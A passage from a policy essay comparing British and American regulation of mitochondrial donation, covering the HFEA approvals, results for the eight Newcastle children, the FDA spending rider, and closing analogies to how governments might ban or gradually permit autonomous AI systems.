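The HFEA had approved 35 patients by 1 July 2025 (HFEA, 2025). *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the HFEA had approved all 32 applications it had decided by the time of the study. This does not necessarily mean that the regulator approved applications without scrutiny, because the clinic had already turned away or redirected most candidates. Doctors had referred 196 women to the clinic, and many withdrew, became pregnant naturally or could use embryo testing instead.

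Demand was much lower than the researchers had predicted. Before the vote, they estimated that the treatment would help 10 to 20 families a year at first and about 80 once clinics had more experience. The HFEA has approved about five patients a year since 2018. The ban had therefore probably kept fewer families from treatment than Parliament had reason to believe when it voted.

### What happened to the children

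Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues (2025) published the Newcastle clinic's results in *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease*. By then, nineteen women had undergone pronuclear transfer. Seven had given birth, one of them to identical twins, and an eighth was pregnant.

Doctors tested the newborns' blood for the mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA, a little of which always moves across with the nucleus. The standard test found none in five of the eight babies. In the other three, the faulty DNA made up 5%, 12% and 16% of their mitochondrial DNA, which doctors consider too little to cause disease. These results are strong evidence that the treatment reduces how much faulty DNA a child inherits, because some of the mothers had only faulty mitochondrial DNA and would otherwise have passed on only that. They are weaker evidence that the treatment prevents illness,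 because some people with these faults never become ill.

Five of the eight children had no reported medical problems. One developed a heart rhythm disorder and high levels of fat in the blood, both of which responded to treatment. Another had a form of epilepsy that stopped without treatment, and a third child had a urinary infection. All eight seemed to be developing normally, but only two were old enough for a formal assessment at 18 months.

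McFarland and colleagues could not tell whether the treatment caused any of these problems, since ordinary IVF also raises the risk of heart defects. Eight children are too few to detect even fairly common harms. If the treatment caused a serious problem in one child in ten, there would be a 43% chance that none of the eight had it.

The mother's mitochondrial DNA might also multiply after birth. In laboratory studies, it completely replaced the donor's in about 20% of stem cell lines grown from such embryos. In a small trial of a related technique for infertility, between 40% and 60% of one baby's mitochondrial DNA came from the mother, out of six babies tested. Hyslop and colleagues therefore call the treatment a "risk reduction strategy" and want to follow more children for longer. British rules also forbid clinics to test these embryos for the mother's mitochondrial DNA before transfer,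 so doctors could not choose the embryos with the least.

In their March 2026 review, *Revisiting the promise and pitfalls of mitochondrial replacement therapies*, Nuno Costa-Borges, who led the infertility trial, and the geneticist Dagan Wells conclude that recent data still raise questions about how reliably the techniques prevent disease. Australia, the second country to legalise the treatment explicitly, is nevertheless preparing a national trial, according to *New UK data raise questions about MRT risks*, a UA.News summary of a report by the medical news site STAT.

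### Did Parliament have enough evidence, and did it use its own judgement?

The stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler thinks Parliament acted too soon. After two research groups published worrying laboratory results in 2016, he wrote that the previous year's vote had been "more political than scientific", in a comment that BioEdge reprinted. The government had told Parliament that it could now consider whether the techniques were "safe enough", although the panel's list of experiments was unfinished.

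The 2016 results also help the case for the British procedure, because the HFEA still had to decide and its panel could consider them before any patient began treatment. Parliament's vote would have been reckless if it had allowed treatment to begin the next day, but it was easier to defend with another safety review still to come. However, when the legislature votes first, the regulator may find it hard to refuse a treatment that lawmakers have just endorsed and families are waiting for. It is impossible to tell from the HFEA's decision whether this affected it, since a careful regulator could also have allowed cautious use.

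Parliament relied on the experts for the science, as Howe told the Lords. But the expert reports did not settle the question for everyone, since a quarter of the MPs who voted opposed the regulations. Deben's amendment in the Lords failed, but it brought the debate into a full chamber, where 328 peers voted, and probably led to more scrutiny.

Members could not amend the regulations, which was a greater restriction on their judgement. The Nuffield Council wanted clinics to offer the treatment only within a research study, but the regulations did not require one. The clinic has to offer follow-up, but parents can decline it. An MP who wanted to make follow-up compulsory could only reject the regulations or vote for them and hope that the HFEA would add the condition. A preliminary stage at which committees could suggest changes, as Congress has for trade agreements, would have helped.

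Follow-up matters more for mitochondrial donation than for most treatments because some effects may appear only in adulthood or in the next generation. The Newcastle team plans to follow the children to the age of five, which Knoepfler considers far too short. *Early encouraging mitochondrial donation study produced 8 babies but long road ahead* (2025), on his blog The Niche, quotes the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen, who wants data on several generations.

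### The American spending clause

Congress has restricted the treatment through the FDA's annual funding laws. Since December 2015, these laws have barred the agency from considering any trial in which researchers deliberately create or alter a human embryo so that it carries a heritable genetic change, as Advisory Board (2019) reports. A trial of a new treatment can normally begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency stops it. The laws therefore also provide that no such application may take effect, because otherwise applications that officials were forbidden to read could have taken effect by default.

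The FDA had already asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, whether trials of mitochondrial donation would be ethical. Their expert committee reported in February 2016, about seven weeks after the clause became law. It concluded that trials could be permissible if laboratory evidence supported them, if they were limited at first to women likely to pass on a serious disease, and if researchers followed the children for years.

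The committee also wanted the first trials to use only male embryos. Men do not pass on their mitochondria, so a mistake would have harmed one generation at most. Britain did not adopt this restriction, and four of the eight babies born there through mitochondrial donation are girls. The American committee therefore proposed a more reversible first step than Britain took, but the FDA could not act on the proposal.

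The clause expires with each spending law unless Congress renews it, but in practice it works more like a permanent ban. An expiry date forces a real decision only if members have to vote on the ban separately, and a member who dislikes this clause cannot block it on the floor without also blocking money for the whole agency. The simplest way to write the next year's law is to copy the last one. When Congress misses its deadline, its stopgap laws normally carry over the previous year's restrictions.

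Opponents of the clause came closest to removing it in 2019, when a House subcommittee left it out of the next year's bill. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *What Rider?*, the full Appropriations Committee restored it with support from both parties about two weeks later, on 4 June. The clause is now section 734 of the funding bill for the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill passed on 4 June 2026. That vote was on the House's version, which still had to become law.

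The Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, defends the restriction. In comments reprinted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Center for Genetics and Society calls for rejection of life-saving therapy*, the group's director, Marcy Darnovsky, argued that the changes are irreversible for the child and "for every generation that follows". Darnovsky added that women at risk already have safe alternatives. They can use a donor's egg or adopt, for example, but the child will then not be genetically related to them. Embryo testing preserves that relationship, but it cannot help a woman whose mitochondrial DNA is all faulty.

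Congress has also kept the clause because it covers gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose DNA he had edited as embryos, and few members of Congress wanted to appear to permit that. A member who supports trials of mitochondrial donation but opposes gene editing has to accept or reject both, unless Congress rewrites the clause. British legislators avoided this problem in 2008 by limiting their exit clause to mitochondrial disease. An AI ban could likewise include a separate exit clause for each kind of system, so that fear of the most dangerous systems would not keep the others banned.

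### The two routes compared

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged the science | HFEA panel: three reports from 2011 to 2014 and a fourth in 2016 | National Academies committee: one report in 2016 |
| Who judged the ethics | Nuffield Council advised; Parliament decided | The same committee advised; Congress decided before it reported |
| Time in the legislature | Ten weeks from draft to approval | Renewal with each year's spending law |
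| Time with the regulator afterwards | 22 months to permit cautious use, 3 to license a clinic, and nearly 12 to approve patients | None, because the FDA may not consider an application |
| Evidence from patients by July 2025 | Eight births, with follow-up | No authorised trial |

Getting from Newcastle's request to the first approved patient took Britain about eight years, including ten weeks in Parliament. Requiring a vote added little delay, because most of the time went on research and review that a regulator acting alone would also have needed.

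The American restriction has produced no evidence about whether it should end. Congress can learn from the children born through mitochondrial donation in Britain only because Britain took the risk. The restriction also did not stop John Zhang, an American doctor, from treating a patient abroad. His team created an embryo in New York and transferred it to the patient in Mexico, and the child was born in 2016. The FDA warned Zhang the next year that such research could not legally proceed in the United States. Other births followed in Ukraine and Greece. Regulators may learn less from treatment that moves abroad to avoid a ban than from a supervised trial at home, because nobody has to report the failures.

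### Limits of the comparison

The two countries differ in too many ways to credit the results to procedure alone. A British government normally controls a majority in the Commons and faces no presidential veto. Britain has also had a specialist fertility regulator since 1990, while the United States has none. American arguments about embryos are closely tied to abortion. Congress might have kept its restriction even if it had held a British-style vote.

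It is also too early to know which country was wrong. If the children stay healthy, the American restriction will have denied some families a useful treatment. If the mothers' faulty DNA multiplies as the children grow, the restriction will look prudent, though Congress may have been lucky, since it acted before its own experts reported.

Mitochondrial donation is easier to release gradually than general autonomous AI. The HFEA can approve one patient, wait for the results and refuse the next. A mistake could harm a child and that child's descendants, but it would not spread to other people. No company stood to gain or lose billions of dollars from Parliament's vote. It was reasonable for Parliament to vote before the final safety review because the HFEA could still refuse every application. Voting in that order would be much riskier for AI if the vote itself allowed developers to release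 model weights.
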